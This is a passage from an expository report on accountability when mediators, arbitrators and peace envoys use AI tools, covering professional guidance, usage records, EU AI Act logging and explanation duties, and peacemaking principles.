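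Fairness is another argument for secrecy. The California judges thought it might be unfair for a client to quote private talks with a lawyer when the lawyer could not describe the mediation to put them in context. A mediator accused of misstating the hospital's position would have the same problem if the rules admitted the contractor's account but excluded the hospital's brief.

Justice Ming Chin reluctantly agreed with the result in *Cassel*. He called the loss of accountability for incompetent or even deceptive lawyers "a high price to pay" and suggested that legislators could allow mediation evidence only in malpractice cases. One mediator, writing in *Mediation Confidentiality* (2013), welcomed California's strict rule when the courts first confirmed it but later decided that this had been a mistake. The Uniform Act already has an exception like the one Chin suggested, and it limits what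 a court may admit to the part of the communication it needs. Its drafters defend the exception partly on the ground that mediators generally need no licence, so lawsuits and lost business have to drive out the bad ones.

The drafters tell worried parties that anyone who knows the rules can ask for proof before relying on a statement. That is good advice for a company with a solicitor, but it works less well for AI errors, because a party has little reason to ask for proof of a statement that seems to come from a mediator who has read the file.

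The case for an exception to confidentiality is stronger for AI use than for most of what happens in a mediation. Candour depends on protecting what the parties said, and a record that the mediator uploaded two briefs to a particular model at 08:15 and never opened the originals reveals almost nothing about either party. A court could admit that record without disclosing the hospital's bottom line, and could read page 41 and the summary in private to see whether they match. This would usually be enough to show carelessness. Proving that the contractor would have kept its £200,000 would still require evidence of what the hospital would have accepted, which is the kind of information that confidentiality exists to protect.

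The Uniform Act's exception also covers complaints of professional misconduct, which are usually cheaper than a lawsuit. The person complaining does not normally have to prove a financial loss, but the mediator must have broken one of the professional body's rules about AI.

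## Professional guidance on disclosure, checking and records in civil and family mediation

Most codes of conduct for mediators and arbitrators contain little or nothing about AI, according to *AI and ADR Neutrals*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. A party with a complaint about a mediator's use of AI may therefore struggle to name a rule that the mediator broke. Professional bodies have issued guidance instead. Nearly all of them want mediators to be open about using AI and to check its output, but hardly any ask mediators to record how they used it.

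### The International Bar Association's guidelines

In June 2025 the International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide association of lawyers, published *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation*, one of the first international texts on AI written specifically for mediation. Part one suggests uses for mediators, parties, their lawyers and mediation institutions. Part two sets out the risks and proposes ways to manage them, and these safeguards apply to all the suggested uses. Part three is a sample statement for telling the others in a mediation that someone has used AI or plans to.

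Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process*, a second column in the same magazine, lists uses of AI that include document synthesis, risk analysis, settlement drafting and choosing a mediator. Its safeguards concern the parties' freedom to decide, confidentiality, the mediator's neutrality and a balanced process in which both sides can take part fully.

According to the same column, users of the sample statement identify their tools, refer to the tools' terms and conditions, acknowledge their data protection duties, promise to protect confidentiality and confirm that they will not treat AI output as the final authority. This gives parties useful information about the mediator's software but, like a general clause in the mediation contract, does not help them identify which remarks to doubt.

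The guidelines also leave out systems that follow fixed rules, such as search engines and chatbots with ready-made answers. They probably don't cover a spreadsheet that multiplies a claim's value by the chance of winning, but they do cover a language model that does the same calculation, even though a party who settles on a wrong figure loses the same amount either way. It is less clear whether they cover the Yemen tool, because the IBA's definition mentions recognising patterns but concentrates on systems that create content.

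McLaughlin (2026) notes in *AI and Mediation* that the guidelines are voluntary. His slides list several stronger options for discussion, including compulsory disclosure, independent accuracy tests with published results, and clearer professional insurance for mediations that involve AI. He also asks whether a mediator who presents an AI-generated settlement structure without materially changing it is still preparing or has begun to intervene. The answer matters because much of the guidance treats preparation as the safer stage.

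### Later guidance compared

The Family Mediation Council published its nine principles for England and Wales in February 2026. Virginia's Judicial System published *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* in July, and the Singapore Mediation Centre published *Prompt Engineering for Mediators*, which contains six rules, in August. For arbitrators, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) updated its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* in September 2025.

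| | Family Mediation Council | Virginia's Judicial System | Singapore Mediation Centre | Ciarb (arbitrators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Only through the request for consent | In advance, if the technology may affect the process in a substantive way | Be transparent, with a sample statement to adapt | Consult the parties about any tool |
| Consent | Needed for the tool and for storing client data | Informed consent from all parties | Needed before private-meeting material goes into any tool | Do not use a tool if the parties disagree about it |
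| Checking | Check outputs manually | Review for accuracy, clarity and completeness | Verify every output before relying on it or sharing it | Verify independently and do one's own research |
| Records | None | None | Keep significant prompts, and note material reliance where other rules require it | Decisions on AI use go in a procedural order |
| Who answers | The mediator, under existing codes | The mediator, under existing standards | The mediator | The arbitrator, for every part of the award |

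Virginia's guide gives parties the right to leave the mediation if they are uncomfortable with any of the technology. But someone who only wants the mediator to read the brief personally would have to give up the mediation to use that right. The guide's advice that mediators not use technology that makes any party uncomfortable protects such a person better. Singapore has the strictest rule on private meetings. Anything a party says there must be kept out of every AI tool unless the party consents and a clear, audited arrangement with the provider covers the tool.

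The Virginia guide suggests that mediators can ask a general chatbot about its own privacy and security protocols. This is weak advice, because a chatbot can be as wrong about its protocols as about anything else. The provider's written terms are a much safer source, a view partly supported by the guide's own recommendation to use primary sources.

Everyone agrees that AI output should be checked. Virginia's word "completeness" matters most, because the most serious errors in AI summaries tend to be omissions. Singapore's sample prompts make omissions a little easier to spot. They include an instruction for the model to name the source document for each event in a chronology, and another to list missing facts as questions instead of filling the gaps.

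Checking an AI summary against the source is much easier than writing a good summary, because a mediator with the source page open only has to notice, for example, that it contains a condition the summary omits. McLaughlin cites a benchmark from February 2025 in which the best AI tool scored 77.2% on summarising documents and lawyers scored 50.3%, so a mediator who corrects a summary from memory may make it worse.

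McLaughlin also cites research in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those tools are older than today's models, so the rate is probably lower now. At 17%, a mediator who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors were independent. That risk is a good reason for Singapore's rule about verifying every output.

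The Singapore Mediation Centre asks mediators to keep records of their AI use, while the English and Virginian texts in the table do not. It tells mediators to keep significant prompts on file. Where an institution's policies or professional duties require it, they should also keep "an appropriate record" of any material reliance on AI.

Arbitration bodies have thought more about reproducing an AI output. Ciarb's template agreement requires a party to identify the AI tool and version it used, and to disclose its prompts if the arbitrators need them to reproduce a result. Arbitrators must disclose their own use of AI in advance, but the template does not require them to disclose their prompts. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 arbitration guidelines list the details that help someone reproduce or evaluate an output: the tool's name, version and settings, how the person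 used it, the complete prompt and the output.

SVAMC is stricter than the mediation bodies about delegation, since arbitrators may not hand any part of their personal mandate to AI. It is more relaxed than Singapore or Virginia about disclosure, which it considers generally unnecessary and leaves to be decided case by case. Ciarb goes further than either, with a long-form procedural order that requires arbitrators to give written notice before they start a high-risk use and allows 14 days for comments. If a party asks for a hearing, the arbitrators must decide within 14 days after it, and may not go ahead if they miss the deadline. The order leaves the list of high-risk uses blank for each tribunal to fill in. Ciarb may change its approach, since it asked for views by 26 May 2026 on revising the guideline, according to the law firm Wiggin.

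No mediation could run on that timetable, and most would not need to, because a mediator can explain a proposed use of AI to both lawyers in two minutes and get an answer immediately.

All these bodies hold the human user responsible, as do the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) in guidance for mediators, arbitrators, judges and lawyers. According to UMass Amherst (2026), which hosts the NCTDR, practitioners should clearly disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for decisions made with its help. The guidance includes a checklist of questions to answer before using a tool, covering fairness, access, legal compliance and data protection. A mediator who dated and saved the answers would have a record of why they chose the tool, though not of what it did in a particular case.

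Under Ciarb's arbitration guidance, using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility unless the arbitrators and the parties expressly agree otherwise in writing. A similar clause in a mediation agreement could leave a party that relied on a bad AI summary with no one to claim against.

The professional bodies have paid less attention to whoever chooses the tool. The Family Mediation Council considers it impractical to issue guidance on individual products, so it expects each mediator to research how a tool works, where it stores data and what other data it can reach. The mediator should test the tool before use and review it whenever the product or its terms change. A sole practitioner is unlikely to do this well, but a mediation centre could do it once for its whole panel. In the hospital case, the centre chose the tool.

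### Work in progress in Brazil

In Brazil, little of the official regulation of AI applies to private mediators. The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615/2025 requires human supervision of AI in the courts and bans systems that hinder human review, but it does not cover private mediation. CONIMA, the national council of mediation and arbitration institutions, is drafting best-practice guidelines for mediation and arbitration. A member of its AI committee, writing in Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, calls the mediation section "very much a work in progress".

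One of the member's observations weakens much of the other guidance. In mediation, the "human in the loop" who checks the summary is the same busy mediator who wanted it, whereas people who recommend this safeguard often imagine a separate reviewer.

Until CONIMA finishes, some Brazilian mediators work under the rules of individual institutions. The arbitration and mediation centre of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce issued guidance on 17 July 2025 that covers mediation, according to *Generative AI Guidelines*, a list maintained by the legal software company Eperoto. Chambers' *CAM-CCBC Issues Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* reports that the guidance requires everyone involved to make sure their use of AI respects confidentiality, data protection law and ethical standards, but leaves existing duties unchanged.

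### When to tell the parties

Slaw's column on disclosure describes three approaches among mediators and arbitrators.

The most common view at present is that mediators need not disclose their use of AI for support tasks. Lawyers don't announce that they used a research database or a proofreading program, and a mediator who uses AI to organise issues or tidy a letter is in much the same position. The best argument for this view is that the mediator answers for the work in any case. Routine notices might also lead mediators to treat disclosure as a substitute for checking. The weakness is that "support" can cover tasks with serious consequences, such as the hospital summary, which cost the contractor £200,000.

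With **limited disclosure**, the mediator includes a general sentence about AI use in the mediation agreement or a statement of practice. The main reason to do this is trust, since a party who finds out later may wonder what else the mediator kept quiet. It also takes little effort. Several mediators in Santa Clara Law's *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026) put such a sentence in their agreements and have not met resistance from parties, though some of those parties may not have read it.

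**Substantive disclosure** means that the mediator tells the parties when AI has contributed to analysis, predictions or recommendations. The column connects it particularly with arbitration, where the decision binds the parties, but the best argument for it applies to mediation too. The parties and their lawyers know the dispute better than the mediator, and they can correct an AI estimate only if they know about it and its assumptions.

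Labelling a message as AI-generated changes how people receive it. Slaw's column on risk warns that a settlement range may look objective because a machine produced it. CEDR's *The Role of AI in Mediation* treats a similar effect as an advantage, since parties see AI-generated options as neutral. Telling a party that a figure came from AI without explaining the assumptions behind it may therefore give a weak figure more weight than it deserves. By contrast, the label can make expressions of empathy less effective. McLaughlin cites studies, the largest with 6,282 participants, in which AI-written empathetic replies made people feel heard, but much less so once they knew that a machine had written them.

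According to CEDR, some mediators get the parties' consent, enter an anonymised case summary and each side's interests into an AI tool, and go through the suggested options with the parties. These mediators do not have to decide how much to disclose about the output, because the parties have seen it.

Slaw's table sorts eleven uses of AI by risk and gives a safeguard for each. Practising on an invented dispute is low risk. Summarising anonymised briefs, planning an agenda and translating are moderate. The four high-risk uses are estimating the outcome of a case or a settlement range, running AI during live sessions, drafting settlement terms and preparing a mediator's proposal. A mediator could combine three approaches to disclosure, saying nothing about the low-risk uses, mentioning the moderate ones in the agreement to mediate and explaining each high-risk use when it comes up.

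This approach is the most sensible, though its grades need some work. The table gives summaries of anonymised briefs the same grade as generic checklists and FAQs, which seems wrong given the harm a bad summary can do. The safeguard for summaries is better than the grade, because it requires mediators to check them against the original for anything added, omitted or distorted.

The guidance also differs on whether some uses are acceptable. Slaw's column allows the use of AI to estimate what a claim is worth, with precautions. Singapore's guidance tells mediators not to ask AI which party is legally stronger or what settlement is fair, and several of its sample prompts tell the model not to predict outcomes. A mediator could therefore follow one text and go against the other by asking AI a single question.

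### What a usage record would need to hold

A usage record is a note of which AI tool someone used, on what material, for what purpose, and how they checked and used the output. The invented case below shows what the record would need to contain for someone to find a mistake later.

A distributor is suing a manufacturer for £500,000 in lost profits. Before the mediation, the mediator asks a language model what the claim is worth. The model multiplies the sum by the chance of winning, then subtracts the £80,000 that the distributor would spend on a trial whether it won or lost:

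0.60 × £500,000 − £80,000 = £220,000

The 60% combines two estimates. The model gave the distributor a 75% chance of proving that the manufacturer broke the contract, and an 80% chance of proving that it had complained in time and in the right form, as the contract required. Multiplied together, they make 60%. The model chose 80% because the distributor's brief describes the complaint as prompt and proper. The complaint itself is in an annex that the mediator did not upload, and it went to the wrong address. A lawyer who had seen it would have put the second chance at 60%, so the distributor's overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%:

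0.45 × £500,000 − £80,000 = £145,000

A manufacturer offers £180,000 to settle a distributor's claim. The mediator tells the distributor in private that AI values the claim at £220,000, so the distributor refuses the offer, goes to trial and loses. The offer was £40,000 too low if the distributor had a 60% chance of winning, but £35,000 more than the claim was worth if the chance was 45%.

| Item in the record | Entry in this case | Do the mediation texts ask for it? |
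|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name of the product and type of licence | The IBA's sample statement names the tool to the parties |
| Version and time | Model version, 08:15 on the day | No |
| Material | Both briefs, without annexes | No |
| Prompt | "What is this claim worth after the claimant's costs?" | Yes, in Singapore, if significant |
| Output | The full answer, ending in £220,000 | No |
| Assumptions | 75% for the breach, 80% for the complaint, £500,000, £80,000 | Slaw's column says to identify and test them, but not to write them down |
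| Checks | The two sums, against the briefs. Complaint not checked | All ask for checking, none for a note of it |
| Use | Gave £220,000 to the distributor in private at 14:10, as an AI estimate | Singapore, where other rules require a note of material reliance |

The prompt is the only item here that Singapore clearly wants kept on record. On its own it would reveal little, because it does not show which files were submitted with it.

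An investigator could find the mistake in a few minutes from the recorded material, assumptions and checks. The 80% depends on a document, the record shows that the mediator left out the annexes, and the annex shows the wrong address. The line on checks shows that the mediator confirmed the two easy figures and skipped the doubtful one. If the record held only "60%", the investigator would have to guess whether the model's estimate was too high for the breach or for the complaint.

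Because a model may describe its own reasoning inaccurately, the mediator should ask for the separate estimates first and then do the multiplication openly, so that the £220,000 follows from the numbers in the record.

If the mediator anonymised the briefs before the AI analysis, as most of the guidance recommends, the record should contain the redacted copies. An assistant who removes names and identifying details can also remove something important, and the original briefs would not show that.

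Privacy measures can also make it harder to keep records. According to McLaughlin, MAIA, the case-preparation tool of the Singapore International Mediation Centre, deletes its data after five minutes of inactivity. This protects the parties, but the output is lost unless the mediator saves a copy first. That copy would become a confidential mediation document, so whether a court could see it would depend on local law.

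Writing eight lines takes perhaps five minutes, which is reasonable for a figure that may decide whether a case settles but too long for a scheduling email. If the parties agreed to it at the start, the mediator could keep the record until the time limit for complaints has passed and then delete it.

As with a mediator's proposal, showing the assumptions to the distributor's lawyer might have revealed the wrong address before anyone rejected the offer. The mediator could also have avoided using an AI forecast by asking the lawyer whether the distributor's chance of winning was above or below 52%. Below 52%, the £180,000 offer was worth accepting, because 0.52 × £500,000 − £80,000 = £180,000.

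### What happens to a mediator who ignores the guidance

The mediation texts in the table set no penalties of their own and can be enforced, if at all, only through existing rules. The Singapore guide includes a reminder that the centre's Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Rules apply to mediators it appoints. The Family Mediation Council tells mediators to make sure any AI tool they use lets them comply with the Council's codes of practice, so a mediator who put a couple's financial details into a public chatbot could face a complaint about confidentiality.

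Such a complaint has more effect when the mediator depends more on the body that hears it. In England and Wales, separating couples usually have to attend an assessment meeting with an authorised family mediator before they apply to court. A family mediator who lost the council's accreditation would lose that work. Virginia's courts certify the mediators who take cases that judges refer, so a mediator who lost certification would lose those referrals. Commercial mediators are harder to discipline. A centre can remove them from its panel or quietly stop appointing them, but they generally need no licence and can keep taking private cases.

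In arbitration, the sanctions in Ciarb's guideline apply to parties, who may have to pay costs or have the arbitrators draw conclusions against them if they hide their use of AI. An arbitrator who misuses AI risks having a court annul the award, as happened in Quebec. Mediators do not face this risk because they do not issue awards.

A promise to the parties may be easier to enforce than guidance. The sample clause in Slaw's risk column commits the mediator to reviewing any AI-assisted output independently before using it in the mediation. A mediator who signs this and then repeats an unread summary has broken the contract, although the same contract may exclude liability. The Singapore sample statement goes further in one respect, because the mediator tells the parties, "I independently assess the outputs". Rules like Florida's probably excuse a mediator who honestly believes a false summary,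 but a mediator who makes that statement without ever checking an output knows it is untrue.

Proving that nobody checked remains difficult, and voluntary records can make it harder. A careful mediator who writes "complaint not checked" creates evidence for a disciplinary panel, while a careless one who writes nothing leaves the panel with two conflicting memories of a private meeting. Making a missing record a breach in itself would address this, and there is a precedent in litigation. In November 2023 Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, ordered lead trial lawyers to certify that they had verified any AI-generated content and to keep their prompts, or face sanctions, according to Eperoto. A mediation centre could put a similar requirement in its panel rules, covering the material, the assumptions and the checks as well as the prompts. A party who asked for a record that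 did not exist would then have grounds for a complaint without having to prove what the model got wrong.

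## The EU AI Act's rules on logs, oversight and explanation in dispute resolution

Professional bodies mostly let mediators decide whether to keep records of their AI use, but EU law will make records compulsory for some tools. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, requires "high-risk" systems to log their own operation and allow a person to oversee them. Anyone harmed by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation. These rules will cover many of the tools that arbitrators use, but probably not most mediators' tools, for a debatable reason.

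### What makes a tool high-risk

Point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI meant to help a court research and interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (ADR), which includes arbitration and mediation. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, adds that a tool for ADR bodies is high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

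The European Commission had to publish guidelines on these categories by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft in November, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

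The Commission's draft treats a tool for judges as high-risk if it helps either to interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to the facts, although the Act joins the two tasks with "and". The tool does not have to recommend a result, and human review of its output does not change the classification, which depends on the purpose for which the maker sells the tool. The draft's passages on ADR use "and" in one place and "or" in another. The difference matters for mediators because a tool that only summarizes briefs interprets facts without applying any law, so it would qualify only under "or".

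The Commission considers that a procedure such as mediation has no legal effects if it ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, so an AI tool used in it is not high-risk. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) calls it sensible to distinguish mediation from arbitration, since an arbitral award binds the parties and the outcome of a mediation does not in itself.

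The distinction is weaker than it looks because a signed settlement is usually a contract. The contractor in the hospital case could not simply change its mind about the £200,000. The draft states that mediated agreements generally lack binding legal force, which seems to confuse a binding contract with a document that the authorities can enforce like a judgment. It notes that the EU's Mediation Directive lets the parties have a court make their agreement enforceable, but it does not address whether this would make the mediator's tool high-risk.

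It is hard to resolve whether a tool's high-risk status depends on the settlement being enforceable, because the maker has to classify the tool before selling it, whereas the parties decide whether to seek enforceability when they settle. If it does, the same tool could be high-risk in one mediation and not in the next, and the maker could not know this in advance.

It is also unclear when a mediator uses AI "in a similar way" to a judge. Asking a model what each side needs differs from judging, but asking what a claim is worth comes much closer because the answer depends on applying the law to the facts.

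### The exceptions and three tools

Article 6(3) exempts a tool that would otherwise be high-risk if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone reviews it properly.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

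The maker decides whether an exception applies, and must document its reasons and register the tool. A tool that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable a parent will be, cannot qualify for an exception.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Software that converts scanned documents into text can be exempt, so the scanning firm's program in the hospital case might be too, even though the trouble started there. If one supplier sold the scanning program and the summariser as a single product, the Commission would assess them together.

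| Tool | Used by an arbitrator | Used by a mediator whose parties settle voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript summariser | Transcription alone is not high-risk, but summarising the key arguments may be | Not high-risk under the draft |
| Settlement-range model | High-risk if it values the claim by applying the law to the facts | Not high-risk under the draft, though close to what a judge does |
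| Drafter of binding terms | High-risk if it drafts the award or its reasons, exempt if it only polishes finished text | Not high-risk under the draft, but unsettled if a court makes the terms enforceable |

The Commission puts plain transcripts outside the rules, even though it accepts that mistakes in them may affect people's rights. It also leaves out tools that build a chronology from the evidence without evaluating that evidence. This is questionable because a chronology can omit an event as easily as a summary can omit a condition. If the tool in the altered version of the Quebec case had produced only a timeline, and the timeline had omitted the email of 8 April, the tool would not have been high-risk.

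The Commission does not treat a tool that evaluates a specific case as preparatory, even if a human makes the final decision. This would rule out that defense for a settlement-range model. A drafting tool can count as merely improving finished work only if the improvement does not change anyone's legal or economic position. A tool that turns three agreed bullet points into a contract usually adds deadlines and penalties, so it would fail this test.

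One of the exempt tools compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points that the draft does not address. A similar tool would suit mediators well, as they could use it to check their own notes, and it might have picked up the certificate on page 41. The rules are therefore lighter for AI that checks a human's reading than for AI that reads the file first, which is sensible given the risk of automation bias.

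Software that infers a party's mood from their voice or face on a video call would be high-risk in a mediation even if the agreement binds no one, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately. Users of such software already have to tell the people it analyses that it is in use, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) explains.

### A mediator with a general chatbot

A mediator working alone is probably more likely to use a general chatbot than a specialist product. Under the draft, a chatbot's purpose depends on how its maker presents it in instructions, terms and advertising. If the maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot is high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a judge using the chatbot to write a ruling.

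If a chatbot's maker clearly excludes high-risk uses, the chatbot is not high-risk, but a user who changes its purpose to a high-risk one takes on the maker's legal duties. An arbitrator who sets up an ordinary chatbot to draft awards could take on these duties. A mediator who uses the same chatbot to summarise briefs before a voluntary settlement would not, because the Commission does not regard that use as high-risk.

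The Act imposes duties on anyone who uses a high-risk system, so a mediator might have duties when using a chatbot that is high-risk because employers can screen job applicants with it. Requiring a mediator to keep logs for that reason would be odd, and a court would probably avoid this reading. The European Commission has left users' duties to later guidelines.

It is also unclear whether a lone mediator counts as an ADR body, because the draft mentions mediation centres and arbitration institutions but not individual practitioners. Wolters Kluwer objects that arbitration institutions only administer cases, so the draft may put the duties on the wrong people. The same objection applies to mediation centres.

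The Act's term for a user, "deployer", fits a lone mediator better. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes separate Commission guidelines that define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A lone mediator who picks a chatbot clearly qualifies. In the hospital case, the centre chose the tool and the mediator's side decided how to use it, so both might be deployers.

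### Who holds each duty

| Duty | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The maker | Build the system so that it can record events throughout its life |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | The maker, for logs it controls | Keep them for at least six months |
| Keeping logs (Article 26) | The user, for logs it controls | Keep them for at least six months |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | The maker | Enable the user to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output |
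| Carrying out oversight (Article 26) | The user | Assign it to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The user who took the decision | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Online tools usually store their logs on the maker's servers, so the user may have little to keep.

Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but on this point it only requires the maker to help users stay aware of the tendency. A short warning on the screen might be enough to comply. Such a warning may achieve very little, because a little knowledge of AI did not protect people in the aircraft experiment. Displaying page 41 next to the sentence about the £200,000 would probably do more.

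### What a log would show

Article 12 requires logs that help the maker and the user monitor the system and spot risks. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only in remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for dispute resolution, so a maker might record that someone ran a summary at 08:15 without keeping the prompt or the text.

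Even a full log would answer only some of the contractor's questions. Suppose the tool in the hospital case had recorded that someone uploaded both briefs at 08:15, that it warned of unreadable text at 08:17 and that someone exported the summary at 08:20. From this log, the contractor could infer that the warning disappeared after the export, but not who deleted it, whether the mediator had read the brief on paper, why the mediator called the demand fixed or what the contractor heard in the private meeting. If the mediator wrote a voluntary usage record, it could cover some of these points.

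The contractor might never see the log, because regulators can demand logs from the maker but the Act gives the parties no right to them. A party can complain to the regulator about a breach, or ask a civil court to order disclosure if mediation confidentiality allows it. If the contractor discovered the mistake in the seventh month, the maker and the user might already have lawfully deleted the log.

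Six months may also be too long for a mediator whose tool is high-risk. Mediators usually promise to destroy everything after the case, but that promise could not cover logs the law requires them to keep.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when the user of a high-risk tool bases a decision on the tool's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the user for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

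The Quebec arbitrator told a trade publication what the tool had done. If the arbitration had taken place in the EU under these rules, Osman might have asked him directly. But it is unclear how far Article 86 protects organisations such as Osman. The arbitrator could also have relied on the secrecy of deliberations, since the article allows national law to restrict the right to an explanation.

Mediation does not meet the first condition of the right to an explanation under Article 86, because the mediator takes no decision. The contractor decided to give up the £200,000, so the mediator would owe no explanation even if the summariser were high-risk. A parent who agreed to see less of a child after a faulty analysis would have a much stronger argument that their fundamental rights had suffered, but they too would have made the decision themselves.

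Other transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, do little to fill this gap. They require makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Mondaq, tools that merely assist a human who gives the final response are exempt, so a mediator who repeats a model's sentence does not have to mention the model.

Parties to consumer disputes will have stronger protection. The 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer ADR require that parties be told when an ADR body uses automated means to decide whether to take a case or how it should end. The parties can then request a human review of the outcome, which is more useful than an explanation to someone with a bad result. The amendments also cover software that is not AI.

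### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include dispute resolution.

The delay happened mainly because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. A maker that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards.

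The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a tool being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk tools do not apply until December 2027. A request for an explanation today would probably fail.

The high-risk rules apply to a tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, which gives makers a reason to launch early. Many products replace their underlying language model several times a year, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in design. Tools intended for public authorities, such as a court's own mediation service, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

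### Too heavy for small practices, too light for peace talks

The Omnibus acknowledges that complying has been more burdensome than expected, and most companies in the EU are small. The burden would be heaviest for a lone arbitrator who takes on a maker's duties by changing a chatbot's purpose. That person would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment, and the chatbot's original maker would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Few people with ten cases a year could manage this. Some would stop using AI, and others would use it without telling anyone, which would be worse for accountability.

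The objection is much weaker for someone who only uses a specialist product. The maker does most of the compliance work and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The user has to follow the instructions, supervise the tool and keep any logs it controls. Fines for small firms are capped at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a practice with a turnover of €100,000 risks at most €3,000. The Omnibus also lets small makers use simpler documentation.

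For peace talks, the complaint is that the rules do not apply at all. The Commission's examples of ADR bodies handle civil, commercial, labour and similar disputes, and an envoy does not apply the law to facts as a judge does. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Annex III does not cover civilian software that helps identify who broke a ceasefire, unless the software also does something on the list, such as recognising faces.

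A summariser used in a dispute over a washing machine could therefore need automatic logs if the result binds the shop, while one used in ceasefire talks would not. The Act is meant to set its rules according to risk, but here the requirement depends on the legal form of the outcome. That test is also hard to apply consistently, because a peace treaty between two states has legal effects for both.

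Extending the Act to peace talks would create problems. EU law has limited reach over talks in Muscat or Geneva, although the Act can apply to systems outside the EU if their output is used inside it. Regulators' power to demand logs is a more serious problem. A rebel commander might refuse to speak after learning that a European authority could obtain the record of a private session, and a leaked log could reveal who had offered a concession.

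A peace organisation could get much of the benefit without a change in the law. Makers that sell high-risk tools to arbitrators in the EU will have to build in logs and oversight features, and the organisation could insist on the same features when it buys tools. It would still have to decide who may read the logs.

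## Accountability of peace envoys and mediation organisations

EU law will not make logs compulsory in peace talks, so peace organisations have started to write their own rules on AI. CMI, the Finnish organisation behind the WhatsApp consultation in Yemen, has published ten in its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*. They apply to CMI's internal work as well as its dialogues, so they cover a programme officer who has a chatbot draft a briefing. Principles 4, 6 and 7 matter most for accountability.

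### Three principles and one bad summary

In the earlier example, a tilted summary of ceasefire talks presented the government's conditional offer to open a road as a concession and the rebels' conditional offer to stop shelling as a demand. Suppose the mediator then presses only the rebels, who walk out, and the shelling goes on for another month.

In principle 4, CMI promises to use AI only to support human decisions and says that "responsibility remains with human actors at all times." This rules out the excuse that the software made the choice, but Thompson's problem of many hands remains because the principle does not identify the responsible humans. They could be the mediator, the analyst who ran the summary, the manager who chose the tool or the commander who ordered the shelling.

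Principle 6 is the most demanding if taken literally. It commits CMI to treating AI output as one input among many, and not as a basis for conclusions or decisions. Under this principle, the mediator could not press the rebels based on the summary alone. But this safeguard works only if the other inputs are independent of the summary. If an analyst writes a memo from the same summary, the mediator has two documents but only one source. In Yemen, CMI's staff did better by comparing the AI's themes with the raw answers, but the principle does not require this.

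In principle 7, CMI says it will "seek to ensure" informed consent and clear communication about how the tools work, their limits and how it uses data. This gives the parties some control beforehand, but a party that agreed to AI summaries in March would still not learn in May that a particular remark came from one. CMI's *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (2025), an article about a workshop in Geneva, goes further by calling on organisations to be open about how AI informs their analysis and decisions.

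| Principle | How the team could comply | What the rebels would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Human judgement | The mediator personally decides to press the rebels | The name of the person who answers for the summary |
| 6. Critical use | The mediator also reads the analyst's memo | A log showing that the memo came from the summary |
| 7. Informed consent | Both sides accept AI summaries at the start | Notice that this remark came from AI, and a way to have it corrected |

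It would be unfair to expect a page of principles to include detailed procedures. In October 2025 CMI and two partners, the Agency for Peacebuilding and the CyberPeace Institute, planned a full guide and two courses on responsible use, which could cover a named officer and a log. The officer and log would also help CMI keep another of its promises, to stop using AI when it no longer serves peace, which is hard to judge without a record of the errors.

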